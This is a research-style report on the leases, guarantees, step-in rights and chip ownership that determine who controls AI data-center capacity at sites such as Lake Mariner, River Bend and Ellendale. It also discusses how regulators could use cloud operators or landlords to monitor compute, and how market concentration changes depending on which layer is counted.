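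IREN earns about $1.94 billion a year from Microsoft once all four buildings are running. If the market price of computing rose by 20 percent, IREN could make about $390 million a year more by breaking the contract and renting the chips to someone else. But Microsoft would have to pay the same higher price for replacement chips and could claim the difference as damages. If a court awarded the full amount, IREN would gain nothing. The contract limits liability, however, and a low limit could make a breach profitable. A breach could also hurt IREN's reputation with the customers it needs for the 1.2 GW of gross AI cloud capacity it wants to have by 2027.

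Microsoft's prepayment weakens its position in one respect. Microsoft pays 20 percent of the contract value, about $1.94 billion, before delivery, and IREN credits the money against fees due after the first 24 months. If IREN took the chips away in the first two years, Microsoft would also have to recover the prepayment.

Microsoft also has a say in who uses the chips, because it can assign its capacity to its own customers. IREN would not need to know who those customers were.

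### CleanSpark's tenant in Georgia

CleanSpark, another miner, is leasing out a building and leaving the computing to its tenant. On July 14, 2026, it announced a 20-year triple-net lease for its campus in Sandersville, Georgia. Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement* describes the tenant as a leading global technology company with a high credit rating but doesn't name it. The law firm, which advised CleanSpark, says the lease covers 175 MW of critical IT load, with deliveries from the fourth quarter of 2027. The rent comes to about $1.9 million per MW a year.

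The tenant almost certainly owns the chips or will lease them itself. The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity* (2026) puts the landlord's costs at $10–12 million per MW, or about $1.8–2.1 billion. That would cover a building with power and cooling, but IREN is paying more than twice as much per megawatt for computing equipment alone.

If the tenant also runs the chips, it is its own cloud operator. It can train its own models on them or rent them to an AI developer, and switch between the two as often as it likes. CleanSpark might be able to stop the chips, depending on who runs the power and cooling, but it couldn't reassign them because it would have no administrator's account.

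The tenant also has some control over capacity it hasn't rented. The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* reports that the tenant obtained exclusivity over CleanSpark's entire Texas portfolio of 885 MW. While the exclusivity lasts, CleanSpark presumably cannot offer those sites to anyone else, so the tenant can keep competitors away from five times as much capacity as it has leased, probably for far less than renting it would cost.

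### Hut 8, Fluidstack, Google and Anthropic

At the River Bend campus in Louisiana, four companies share the roles that IREN and Microsoft split between them. Hut 8, which also has a background in bitcoin mining, is developing the site (Hut 8, 2025). Fluidstack is to operate the computing clusters, and Anthropic is to use them. Anthropic expected the capacity to come online by early 2027. The first stage has 330 MW of utility capacity and 245 MW of IT capacity.

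Fluidstack is Hut 8's tenant, and Google guarantees its obligations. The lease lasts 15 years and is worth $7.0 billion, or about $1.9 million per MW a year, close to CleanSpark's rate. Hut 8 (2025) announced that Google's guarantee lasts the full 15 years. It covers all the rent and related costs that Hut 8 passes on to the tenant, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*. The guarantee does not give Google access to the clusters, although Google may be able to replace Fluidstack if Fluidstack defaults.

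The companies did not say in their announcements who owns the chips. If Fluidstack owns them, it has the same power over Anthropic's capacity as CoreWeave has over OpenAI's. If Anthropic owns them, Fluidstack is more like a contractor, and Anthropic could lawfully bring in another operator. A finance company or Google might also own the chips and lease them to one of the others, in which case Anthropic would depend on that lease too. In each case, Fluidstack's staff would have day-to-day access to the management software, so they could reassign the chips even if they had no right to.

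Fluidstack has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more at River Bend, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025). Hut 8 normally has to offer that capacity to Fluidstack before looking for another tenant. Anthropic may separately develop up to 1,050 MW with Hut 8 at other sites. This could give Anthropic capacity without Fluidstack, but neither Anthropic nor Hut 8 has committed to build it.

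The table shows who could stop or reassign the chips in practice, whether or not a contract allows it.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who could reassign them | Who could stop them but not easily reassign them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave in a leased hall, with OpenAI as customer | CoreWeave | CoreWeave, to any customer; OpenAI, among its own uses | Landlord |
| IREN and Microsoft | IREN's subsidiary | IREN, to any customer; Microsoft, among its own users | Utility |
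| CleanSpark and its tenant | Almost certainly the tenant | Tenant | CleanSpark, if it runs the power and cooling |
| Hut 8, Fluidstack, Google and Anthropic | Not public | Fluidstack, to any customer; Anthropic, among its own uses | Hut 8, if it runs the power and cooling |

### Cloud operators as intermediaries for regulators

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use cloud operators to help regulate AI, because these operators can cut off one customer at a time. Governments often have to rely on what AI developers report about themselves. Banks already play a similar role by checking their customers' identities and watching for money laundering, as do airlines by refusing to board certain passengers. Only a few companies can supply enough chips to train the most advanced models, so an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to deal with than a bank regulator does.

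Heim and colleagues propose that these companies protect models and data from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, check whether customers' reports are true, and restrict customers that break the rules. The companies already keep many of these records for billing, and they can close an account. They could probably also recognize a very large training run. But they can't yet check which data a customer used, or block one particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data. Special hardware may eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else.

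An operator can estimate the most computing a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time and the share of that speed they usually reach. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so about 40,000 of them running for 90 days at a third of their top speed would perform 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used that number as its threshold for reporting a training run, but the calculation works for any threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take around 60,000 chips. Based on Pilz and Heim's figures for H100 servers, clusters of 40,000 and 60,000 chips would need about 51 and 77 MW, so either would fit in Barber Lake's first 168 MW.

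A developer could try to avoid detection by splitting its training among several cloud operators. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation uses, a developer would need more than ten operators to keep each share below it, which would be hard to arrange and would slow the training. A developer could also disguise its work, but this would waste expensive computing. False alarms are a more ordinary problem, since even a 5 percent error rate might lead an operator to report too many innocent customers.

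OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is compatible with only part of this proposal. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a binding demand, so a government could enforce rules through CoreWeave. Heim and colleagues also suggest that cloud operators could enforce their own safety rules through their terms of service. CoreWeave can't do this to OpenAI because it gave up the right to cut OpenAI off for misuse. CoreWeave may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime and capacity utilization, and these must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information. Using them to work out whether OpenAI had begun a major training run could break that rule.

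CoreWeave has more freedom with Meta, whose use of the service it is allowed to monitor. But the most advanced developers, whom a regulator would care about most, also have the leverage to negotiate contracts like OpenAI's. A voluntary scheme would therefore miss some of its main targets. Heim and colleagues favor legal obligations, which could override these contracts.

Resale creates another gap. If a regulator asked IREN who was using the chips at Childress, IREN could truthfully answer "Microsoft", and the regulator would then have to ask Microsoft which companies it served. A record-keeping rule would need to cover every company that resells computing, not just the one that owns the machines.

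### Whether a landlord could do the same job

Heim and colleagues focus on companies that own and operate data centers. At a leased site, the building's owner and the cloud operator may be different companies. This causes little trouble if a neocloud rents the building, because a regulator can go to the neocloud. It is a bigger problem if an AI developer leases a building directly and runs its own chips, as Anthropic may do at Rockdale, because the developer would then be supervising itself. Heim and colleagues recognize this problem with in-house computing and suggest whistleblower protections or direct inspections. At a leased site, the landlord is also on the premises as an outsider.

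A landlord could help oversee its tenant. Its guards already help protect the chips from theft, and it could also record the tenant's name, the dates of large deliveries and the electricity used each hour. A regulator that knew what kind of chips the tenant had could use the electricity records to calculate the most computing the tenant could have done. But when the tenant is a neocloud, the landlord generally does not know which companies use the chips over the network. It also cannot tell whether a training run broke a rule about data or safety tests.

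A landlord could enforce rules much less precisely than a cloud operator. If ten customers shared a neocloud's 25 MW hall and one of them broke the law, the cloud operator could close that customer's account. The landlord could cut the power, but this would also stop the other nine, and its lease might forbid a shutoff without a government order. The landlord would also have a financial reason to ignore the violation, particularly if, like Core Scientific in 2026, it got nearly all its income from one tenant.

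A tenant could alter its own records of what its chips did, but it would struggle to hide 100 MW from an electricity meter that the landlord or utility controls. If the tenant told a regulator that a cluster had been idle in March and the meter showed 95 MW all month, the regulator would know the report was false. The regulator would still need the tenant's records to find out what the chips had been doing.

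## Guarantors and lenders who can take over a lease

A company can have a claim on a data hall without owning the building, renting it or running any chips inside. A landlord's lenders often want a richer company than the tenant to guarantee the rent, and that guarantor may ask for the right to take the tenant's place. A lender may want the same right for itself. These step-in rights have no effect while the tenant pays, but they can determine who gets the hall after a default.

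### Google's position at Lake Mariner

TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner that became an AI landlord, runs the Lake Mariner campus in western New York. On August 13, 2025, its subsidiary Akela agreed to lease two buildings there to Fluidstack for ten years each, with more than 200 MW of critical IT load between them. Google signed a "recognition agreement" with Akela and Fluidstack for each building. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) includes the terms but omits the attached lease and the fee schedule.

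Fluidstack leased a third building within days. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) puts the three leases at more than 360 MW and about $6.7 billion over ten years, or roughly $1.9 million per MW a year. Google guarantees $3.2 billion of the $6.7 billion, just under half.

Fluidstack is at the bottom of a chain of leases, and Google stands beside the chain rather than in it.

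| Company | What it holds | Whom it pays rent |
|---|---|---|
| Somerset | About 621 acres of land | Nobody |
| Brookings, a TeraWulf company | A lease of about 43.5 of those acres | Somerset |
| Akela | A sublease from Brookings, and the building itself | Brookings |
| Fluidstack | A lease of the data center | Akela |
| Google | A right, and sometimes a duty, to replace Fluidstack | Nobody, unless Fluidstack defaults |

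Fluidstack could lose its halls if a company higher in the chain defaulted, even if Fluidstack had paid Akela on time. If Brookings stopped paying Somerset, for example, Somerset might end the Brookings lease, and Akela's sublease would normally end with it. Akela assures Google that a separate agreement with Somerset covers this risk. Nobody can end either upper lease without first notifying Fluidstack, which may pay the arrears itself. If the companies above it default, Fluidstack can stay on its existing terms.

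### From a missed payment to a new tenant

Suppose Fluidstack fails to pay rent due on Monday, March 1, 2027, and Google receives a notice and a correct invoice the next day. Google has until March 17 to announce that it will pay and until April 1 to pay. Google has no duty to pay at this stage, but if it does, Fluidstack is not in default and remains the tenant.

If Google does nothing, Fluidstack defaults when its own time to pay runs out. The length of that period is not public, but suppose it ends by March 17. Akela must then notify Google immediately. If the notice arrives on March 18, Google has 30 days to verify the default and choose what to do.

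Google can assume the lease, which means paying the overdue rent and becoming the tenant. All three companies then have 15 days to sign the papers. Fluidstack cannot block the change by refusing to sign, because the agreement treats the papers as signed after that. In some circumstances Google can instead reject the lease, which ends it and requires Google to pay Akela a termination fee.

After a missed payment, Google can also defer the choice. It then pays whatever rent Fluidstack doesn't, while Akela tries to recover the money from Fluidstack and passes on anything it collects. The deferral has no fixed limit, but it ends if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, if Google misses a payment or whenever Google likes. Google then has the rest of its 30 days to choose. Fluidstack keeps the halls during the deferral and can avoid losing them by repaying everything.

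Google cannot defer if Fluidstack is insolvent. The table compares the two cases, assuming that every notice arrives as early as possible and that Google waits until the last day to choose.

| Step | Rent missed on March 1 | Insolvency on March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google learns of the problem | March 2 | March 2 |
| Last day to announce that it will pay the arrears | March 17 | Does not apply |
| Last day to pay them | April 1 | Does not apply |
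| The 30 days begin | March 18 | March 2 |
| Last day to assume, reject or (missed rent only) defer | April 17 | April 1 |
| Google becomes the tenant, if it assumes the lease | By May 2 | By April 16 |
| Google pays the termination fee, if it rejects the lease | By June 16 | By May 31 |

If Google misses the deadline to choose, it is treated as having rejected the lease if it was allowed to do so, and Akela gets a fee; otherwise, Google is treated as having assumed the lease and becomes Akela's tenant.

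A Fluidstack bankruptcy could disrupt the timetable in the right-hand column. The automatic stay could prevent Akela from ending the lease or transferring it to Google, and Fluidstack might want to keep the lease or sell it. This would hurt Google more than Akela, because once Google has chosen to assume the lease, it owes the rent even if nobody ever signs the papers that make it the tenant.

Fluidstack could also default in some other way, for instance by breaking a safety rule. To end the lease for that reason, Akela would have to give Google 30 days' notice, and Google could either take over the lease or let it end without paying a fee.

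### When Google may walk away

Google can reject the lease only if the default comes after the first six years, or if the installed equipment could draw less than half of a "baseline" amount of power. Otherwise it has to become the tenant.

The companies have not explained these limits, but they suit the buildings' lenders. In October 2025, another TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds to finance construction at Lake Mariner. The bonds pay 7.75 percent interest and mature in 2030, according to *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Akela planned to deliver the first two buildings in 2026, so Google's first six years would last until about 2032. A default in a well-equipped building at any time before the bonds mature would therefore bring in Google as the tenant.

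The limits also protect Google. Kohli and colleagues estimate that chips last seven years, so the original ones would be near the end of their life after six. A building less than half full would be expensive to use at any age, because filling 100 MW of empty halls with chips and servers would cost $1.3–1.7 billion by the same authors' figures.

The power test depends on how much power the equipment could draw, whether or not anyone is using it. The baseline figure is blank in the public copy, but suppose it is 200 MW. Google would have to take the lease if Fluidstack had installed machines that could draw 120 MW, even if Fluidstack had then switched them all off. If a lender had repossessed some of the chips and the remaining equipment could draw only 90 MW, Google could reject the lease.

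The agreement has two gaps. It sets no date for measuring the equipment, so a lender that removed chips during Google's 30 days could cause a dispute over whether Google was free to leave. It also defines the baseline only for the first five years of the lease, although the duty to take over lasts for six.

If Google has to take the lease, it gains a right to terminate early, on conditions that TeraWulf did not publish.

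### How a termination fee buys part of the landlord

If Google rejects the lease, Akela sets the termination fee, up to a maximum that depends on the date. Google pays the fee into an account that it and Akela's lenders agree on. Akela then releases Fluidstack from everything it owes under the lease, and Google receives a stake in Akela equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the site, including financing.

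Suppose the site cost $2 billion, of which Akela borrowed $1.5 billion, and the fee is $1 billion. Google would receive half of Akela. If the whole fee went to repay debt, Akela would owe $500 million. If the building were still worth $2 billion, Google's half of Akela would be worth $750 million, so its net loss would be $250 million. But if the building had lost half its value because it had no tenant, Google's half would be worth $250 million.

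Google would then own part of an empty data center it had declined to rent. The agreement sets the size of Google's share but not its voting rights in Akela. If its votes matched its share, Google could influence the choice of the next tenant.

### What happens to Fluidstack's customers

Google would take over the space and its power supply, but not the chips unless it already owned them. The chips might instead belong to Fluidstack, a customer or a finance company, and a lender might have a claim on them.

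The agreement protects only a customer that needs at least 200 MW and has a contract for colocation and managed services, or whoever owns that customer's equipment. If the equipment is still in the building, Google must offer access to the space for 12 months or the rest of the initial lease term, whichever is shorter. It must charge a commercially reasonable rent and let the customer remove its machines. The customer can enforce these promises even though it did not sign the agreement.

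The first two buildings have little more than 200 MW in total, so probably only a customer with nearly all of it would qualify. A customer with 100 MW would have no such protection, leaving it in the same position as Cyxtera's customers.

Google may let a large customer stay beyond 12 months but doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to run the customer's machines, which Fluidstack did. A year is much longer than the notice Cyxtera gave in Amsterdam, but finding another 200 MW could take longer when halls are scarce. Google also develops its own AI models, so it might want the space for itself, and the customer could be one of its competitors.

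### While Fluidstack performs

Google cannot take over the lease as long as Fluidstack pays its rent, stays solvent and keeps its other promises. The recognition agreement gives Google no right to enter the halls and use Fluidstack's machines, choose Fluidstack's customers or cut anyone off. Akela and Fluidstack can apparently amend their lease without asking Google, and Google's obligations would still continue. If Google owns equipment in the building or buys computing from Fluidstack, it may have further rights under other contracts.

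TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) mentions two more recognition agreements, with unnamed "providers" of property for the buildings. Like Google, these providers can correct Fluidstack's defaults and, in certain circumstances, take over the leases. They may be suppliers or owners of chips. TeraWulf did not say whether Google or the providers would have priority if both wanted the same lease.

TeraWulf paid for Google's guarantee with warrants. The warrants for the first two buildings let Google buy 41,011,803 shares at one cent each, about $410,000 in total. Those shares were worth about $480 million at the closing price of $11.70 on November 4, 2026. After the third lease, Google's warrants amounted to about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf on the financing.

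The warrants carry no votes until Google exercises them. It can exercise the warrants for each of the first two buildings once the lease starts or the completion deadline passes. The warrants expire in August 2030. If Google exercised them all, it could influence a merger vote, but a stake of this size would not let it decide who uses Akela's halls.

Google's guarantee takes effect only when each lease starts. Until then, Google has to pledge the warrants to the construction lenders. If Akela never finished a building, the lenders would have no guarantee, but they might be able to sell the warrants.

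### Staying in place when the landlord defaults

If a landlord stops repaying its mortgage, the lender can foreclose and have the building sold. If the mortgage ranks above the lease, the sale can end the lease even if the tenant has paid its rent. A non-disturbance agreement prevents this. In it, the lender promises to leave the tenant in place, and in return the tenant promises to accept whoever buys the building as its new landlord.

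Section 12 of the Ellendale lease, which Applied Digital published, lets the landlord's lenders rank above CoreWeave's lease only if they sign such an agreement. If a lender foreclosed and sold Building 4, CoreWeave would pay its rent to the buyer and could not end the lease because of the sale.

The Japanese bank SMBC already held a mortgage on the property when CoreWeave signed the lease. Most of the relevant clause is missing from the public copy, but CoreWeave evidently had the right to terminate the lease if SMBC did not sign a non-disturbance agreement by a deadline. The landlord could cancel that right by repaying the loan or getting the property released from the mortgage. CoreWeave was apparently willing to give up 150 MW rather than risk losing it in a foreclosure.

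A non-disturbance agreement protects a tenant's right to stay in the building better than its claims for money. The law-firm briefing *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (Clifford Chance, 2026) recommends terms that keep the new owner from taking on the old landlord's debts to the tenant and limit what the tenant can deduct from its rent for the old landlord's failures. A tenant with $10 million of credits for outages might keep its data halls but lose most of that money.

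### Why lenders want leases that are hard to end

Developers often borrow from a bank to build a data center, then repay the bank by selling bonds, which they repay from the rent. Clifford Chance argues that the bond's rating therefore depends largely on the lease. The credit of the tenant and any guarantor sets the highest rating the bond can get, and a tenant's right to leave can lower it.

The firm calls termination for convenience, or leaving without a reason, a "non-starter". At most, it would let a tenant end the lease on the affected part of the site after serious, uncorrected failures by the landlord or a long interruption outside anyone's control. Any option to leave should come with a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. If the grid operator cuts the site's power, the tenant should get a limited rent reduction but no right to terminate. Rating agencies give little or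 no value to extensions that the tenant is free to decline.

Some lenders go further and make the rent independent of service quality. In one arrangement described by Clifford Chance, the tenant pays full rent even after an outage. The landlord pays its lenders first, then credits the tenant for the outage from whatever is left. If nothing is left, the tenant gets no credit.

The lenders' interest in the rent discourages a landlord from cutting off a paying tenant, but it also makes it harder for the tenant to leave a bad landlord. A cloud operator whose leased halls have frequent, short outages might not have grounds to terminate the lease, and it would have to keep paying rent while its customers looked for other providers.

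Lenders also prefer a financially strong tenant to a weak tenant with a strong guarantor. Clifford Chance compares Hut 8's bonds for two data center campuses. At River Bend, Google guarantees Fluidstack's lease, while at Beacon Point in Texas, a hyperscaler is the tenant. Investors accepted an interest rate about 0.2 percentage points lower on the Beacon Point bonds, which would save $6 million a year on $3 billion of debt. The bonds were issued six weeks apart and differed in other ways, so the form of the lease may explain only part of the gap.

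### CoreWeave's new tenant company at Ellendale

In March 2026, CoreWeave and Applied Digital changed the tenant at two Ellendale buildings to satisfy rating agencies while CoreWeave was refinancing debt connected with the buildings. According to Applied Digital, the new debt was rated A3, five steps above CoreWeave's own BB.

On March 30, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, a CoreWeave subsidiary, took over the whole lease of Building 3. It also signed a new lease for two of the four halls in the 100 MW Building 2. CoreWeave's original lease of those two halls is suspended and will resume when the subsidiary's lease ends. Building 4 was not part of the change.

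Lenders can assess a single-purpose subsidiary more easily than a large company with many other debts. But if the subsidiary ran out of money, it would have little besides the project for the landlord to claim. CoreWeave therefore gave the landlord guarantees that take effect only after certain events. It also agreed to provide a $50 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) for its remaining lease of Building 2.

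Applied Digital's *Unconditional Springing Guaranty of Payment and Performance* (2026) lists the events that trigger CoreWeave's guarantee of its subsidiary's lease for Building 3. They include a missed rent payment, the bankruptcy of CoreWeave or the subsidiary, a serious default on the equipment loan, the end of the subsidiary's contract with its customer in the building, and a fall in the loan's rating below an undisclosed level. After any of these, CoreWeave must pay and perform everything the subsidiary owes under the lease, including arrears from before the event. CoreWeave delayed the guarantee until such an event to fit rating agencies' guidelines for investment-grade debt.

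The guarantee also lets the landlord make CoreWeave the tenant again, with the same rights and duties, if the subsidiary goes bankrupt and rejects the lease. CoreWeave cannot insist on taking over the lease, so the landlord could instead try to lease the building to another company that had offered a higher rent. The landlord would then have to find another way to recover its losses from CoreWeave.

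The transfer documents are inconsistent about whether CoreWeave is liable before any of these events. One clause keeps CoreWeave responsible for the lease despite anything to the contrary, and a later clause releases it. Applied Digital describes the result as a release. The inconsistency makes little difference if the subsidiary stops paying, because the first missed payment would trigger the guarantee.

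The lenders gained more than the tenant did. The subsidiary can now pledge the Building 3 lease to a financial institution, which may foreclose on the lease if the subsidiary defaults. A lender with claims on both the lease and the chips could in principle find a new cloud operator for a working data center, whereas a lender with a claim on only the chips would have to move them. The subsidiary gave up the right to take over the building's electricity contract and the right to make certain transfers without the landlord's consent. CoreWeave still has both rights at Building 4.

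### Credit support or an option on scarce capacity

Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner could be meant to help TeraWulf borrow, or to secure data centers Google might want later. Its terms serve both purposes, but most are better suited to helping TeraWulf borrow.

The clearest evidence is that Google was paid. A company that buys an option normally pays for it, but Google received warrants worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as an insurer receives a premium. The termination fee goes to an account agreed with the lenders, and in the early years Google usually has to take the lease even if it doesn't want the space. Bond investors saw the guarantee as support. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported that they placed more than $10 billion of orders for TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of bonds. Rating agencies still rated the bonds two steps below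 investment grade. Clifford Chance says such ratings are typical when a hyperscaler's support is limited or begins only when rent is due, because bondholders bear the risk that nobody finishes the building.

An option on Fluidstack's lease would also tend to become usable when the lease was worth little to Google. If halls were scarce and rents had risen, Fluidstack could probably find customers, or sell its lease to someone who had them. It would be most likely to default in a glut, when Google could rent space elsewhere for less. Google would then have to take over a lease at an above-market rent, which guarantors expect but an option holder would try to avoid.

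Still, Google could gain a lot if Fluidstack failed for reasons of its own while data halls were scarce. Anthropic's Kentucky leases from TeraWulf, signed in July 2026, average about $2.4 million per MW a year, compared with $1.9 million at Lake Mariner. Taking over all 360 MW on the old terms would save Google about $180 million a year compared with paying the Kentucky rate. The true saving might be smaller, because rents often rise each year and the Kentucky leases are twice as long, which would raise their average. Google would also inherit Fluidstack's two options to extend each lease by five years.

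Some of Google's rights have little to do with supporting TeraWulf's debt. Google may take over the lease after a non-monetary default, even though it would owe nothing if it declined. It also has to accommodate a very large customer for only a year, which would eventually free the halls for Google's own use.

Google obtained broader rights in September 2025 at Abernathy, Texas, where TeraWulf and Fluidstack set up a joint venture to build 168 MW. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* puts the guarantee there at $1.3 billion. In the Abernathy version of TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement*, the joint venture is Fluidstack's landlord and rents the land from another company, Aligned. If the joint venture defaults on the ground lease and Fluidstack does not step in, Google can take the joint venture's place as Fluidstack's landlord. Google can also request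 two independent audits of the landlord a year, and the parties must try to give Google a live view of the account that holds the project's money.

Those rights may only be meant to help Google monitor a risky guarantee. Fluidstack was both the tenant and a part-owner of the landlord in the Abernathy lease, so Google had reason to want its own source of information. 钛媒体's *TeraWulf与Anthropic签署20年AI数据中心租约，合同收入约190亿美元* reports that TeraWulf announced the sale of its 50.1 percent share to a group led by Fluidstack in July 2026, and that sale gives Google more reason to want one. The Abernathy agreement also gives Google and the landlord 90 days to find another tenant before Google has to decide whether to take the lease. A company that mainly wanted the building would have little use for such a search. But Google would pay a discounted rent if it took over, which makes the lease more attractive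 to it.

Google's latest deal with TeraWulf looks more like ordinary credit support. On November 4, 2026, TeraWulf disclosed that Google would back Anthropic's 20-year leases of about 401 MW in Hawesville, Kentucky. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the support for each lease begins only when its last hall is ready. Until then, TeraWulf and its lenders bear the risk on $4–4.5 billion of construction. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said the support would help the company obtain competitive long-term debt. Moadel does not mention any right for Google to take over the halls. Anthropic rents them directly from TeraWulf's subsidiary, so it cannot lose the leases through a neocloud's default.

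## How the layer counted changes measures of concentration

At least five companies have some claim on the Lake Mariner data halls that Fluidstack rents in New York. TeraWulf owns the buildings, Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent, and Anthropic is the end customer. AI XPV Platform owns the chips, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI chips and data centers. Anyone measuring how few companies hold the world's AI capacity has to decide which of these five to count.

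AI XPV Platform exists only to own chips. Quartz (2026) reports that a unit of the investment firm Apollo set it up. The platform is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, the chip company Broadcom can take over that lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Google's rights cover the halls and take effect only if Fluidstack defaults. A default by Anthropic could therefore leave Broadcom in charge of chips in halls that Fluidstack still rents.

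### A worked example

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10 percent each add a total of 400. The US antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated under their 2023 merger guidelines.

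The table applies the index to six deals. One of them, Core Scientific's 529 MW agreement with AMD, is actually two sets of leases, according to The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact*. AMD rents 377 MW itself, and unnamed neoclouds rent the other 152 MW. Core Scientific told investors that AMD would provide full credit support for the neocloud space for all 15 years, according to StatementDog's *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. The TeraWulf figure is higher than in the original announcement because Epoch AI now puts the three Fluidstack buildings at 378 MW.

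| Landlord | Tenant | Who stands behind the rent | Known end customer | Critical IT load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | OpenAI, for 260 MW at Denton | 590 |
| Core Scientific | AMD (377 MW) and unnamed neoclouds (152 MW) | AMD | None | 529 |
| Applied Digital | CoreWeave and a subsidiary | CoreWeave | None | 400 |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack | Google, in part | Anthropic | 378 |
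| Hut 8 | Fluidstack | Google | Anthropic | 245 |
| Cipher | Fluidstack | Google, in part | Anthropic | 207 |

The deals add up to 2,349 MW. Core Scientific is the landlord for 1,119 MW, or 47.6 percent, which adds 2,269 points to the index. Applied Digital adds 290, TeraWulf 259, Hut 8 109 and Cipher 78. The index by landlord is about 3,000, about the same as for a market split equally among three or four companies.

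By tenant, the index is about 3,300. CoreWeave has 42 percent, Fluidstack 35 percent, AMD 16 percent and the neoclouds 6 percent, if they are one company. If that company is Fluidstack, the index would be 3,800. Counting the whole AMD agreement as AMD's, as the headlines did, gives an index of 3,500.

Grouping the deals by the company that stands behind the rent also gives an index of 3,500, but Google replaces Fluidstack as the second-largest holder. The index is the same whether the company with 35 percent is a neocloud or a hyperscaler with its own AI models. It also counts Google's claim the same way as CoreWeave's, although Google's depends on a default.

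End customers are the hardest to count. Anthropic has 35 percent and OpenAI 11 percent, which leaves 54 percent with no known user. The index would be about 1,400 if that remainder served thousands of small customers and about 8,000 if it all served Anthropic. Neither extreme is likely. The Next Web reports that AMD has promised Anthropic up to 2 GW of accelerators, so Anthropic could also use some of AMD's halls. VKTR reports that AMD and Core Scientific named no customers when they announced their agreement.

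These numbers illustrate the method and do not measure the market, because the six deals are hand-picked, many of the halls are unfinished, and the set leaves out everything hyperscalers build for themselves. Adding TeraWulf's 401 MW of leases to Anthropic in Kentucky lowers the index to about 2,800 by landlord and 2,600 by tenant, so landlords rather than tenants become the more concentrated layer.

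The landlord index also depends on whether options are counted. AMD has an option on up to 1,925 MW more from Core Scientific through December 2028. Adding that to the original six deals would raise the index from 3,000 to about 5,300, although much of that capacity may never be built.

### How Epoch AI assigns a site

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is one of the most detailed public sources. In November 2026, it listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI defines the "Owner" in each record as the owner of the AI hardware, who may not own or operate the building. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user.

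The database has no field for the landlord. Globaia's (2026) published copy of the records lists Core Scientific's site in Dalton, Georgia, as "CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2", with CoreWeave as the owner, and mentions Core Scientific only in the notes on construction. A researcher could use the database to calculate concentration by chip owner or user, but would have to identify the landlords separately.

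Epoch AI names an owner for 86 of the 96 sites and a user for 71, and marks each as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". A total that treats speculative entries as certain may overstate a company's share. For example, OpenAI is only a speculative user at Dalton.

The owner attributed to a site can also change. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) listed Fluidstack as the owner of a site that would grow to 436 MW, with Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as users. By late August, Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) covered only the 378 MW in Fluidstack's halls, with AI XPV Platform as the owner and Anthropic as the likely user. Fluidstack was still the tenant of the same three buildings, and TeraWulf still owned them, but a comparison of the two months by owner would show Fluidstack losing 436 MW.

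Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a similar revision in October, which changed the chip owner listed for a site in Ulanqab, China, from VNET, a Chinese data center company, to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The new entry is marked speculative. If ByteDance does own the chips, the earlier entry had attributed the tenant's hardware to the landlord.

Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate who owns the world's AI chips, dividing total chip sales among buyers, as its *Methodology* for chip ownership explains. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against each company's capital spending. It puts the chips it cannot assign in a large "Other" category.

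Epoch AI reports that, by this method, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Their combined share puts the index at a minimum of about 890 points, which is what the five would contribute if each held an equal share of about 13 percent. Unequal shares would raise the figure.

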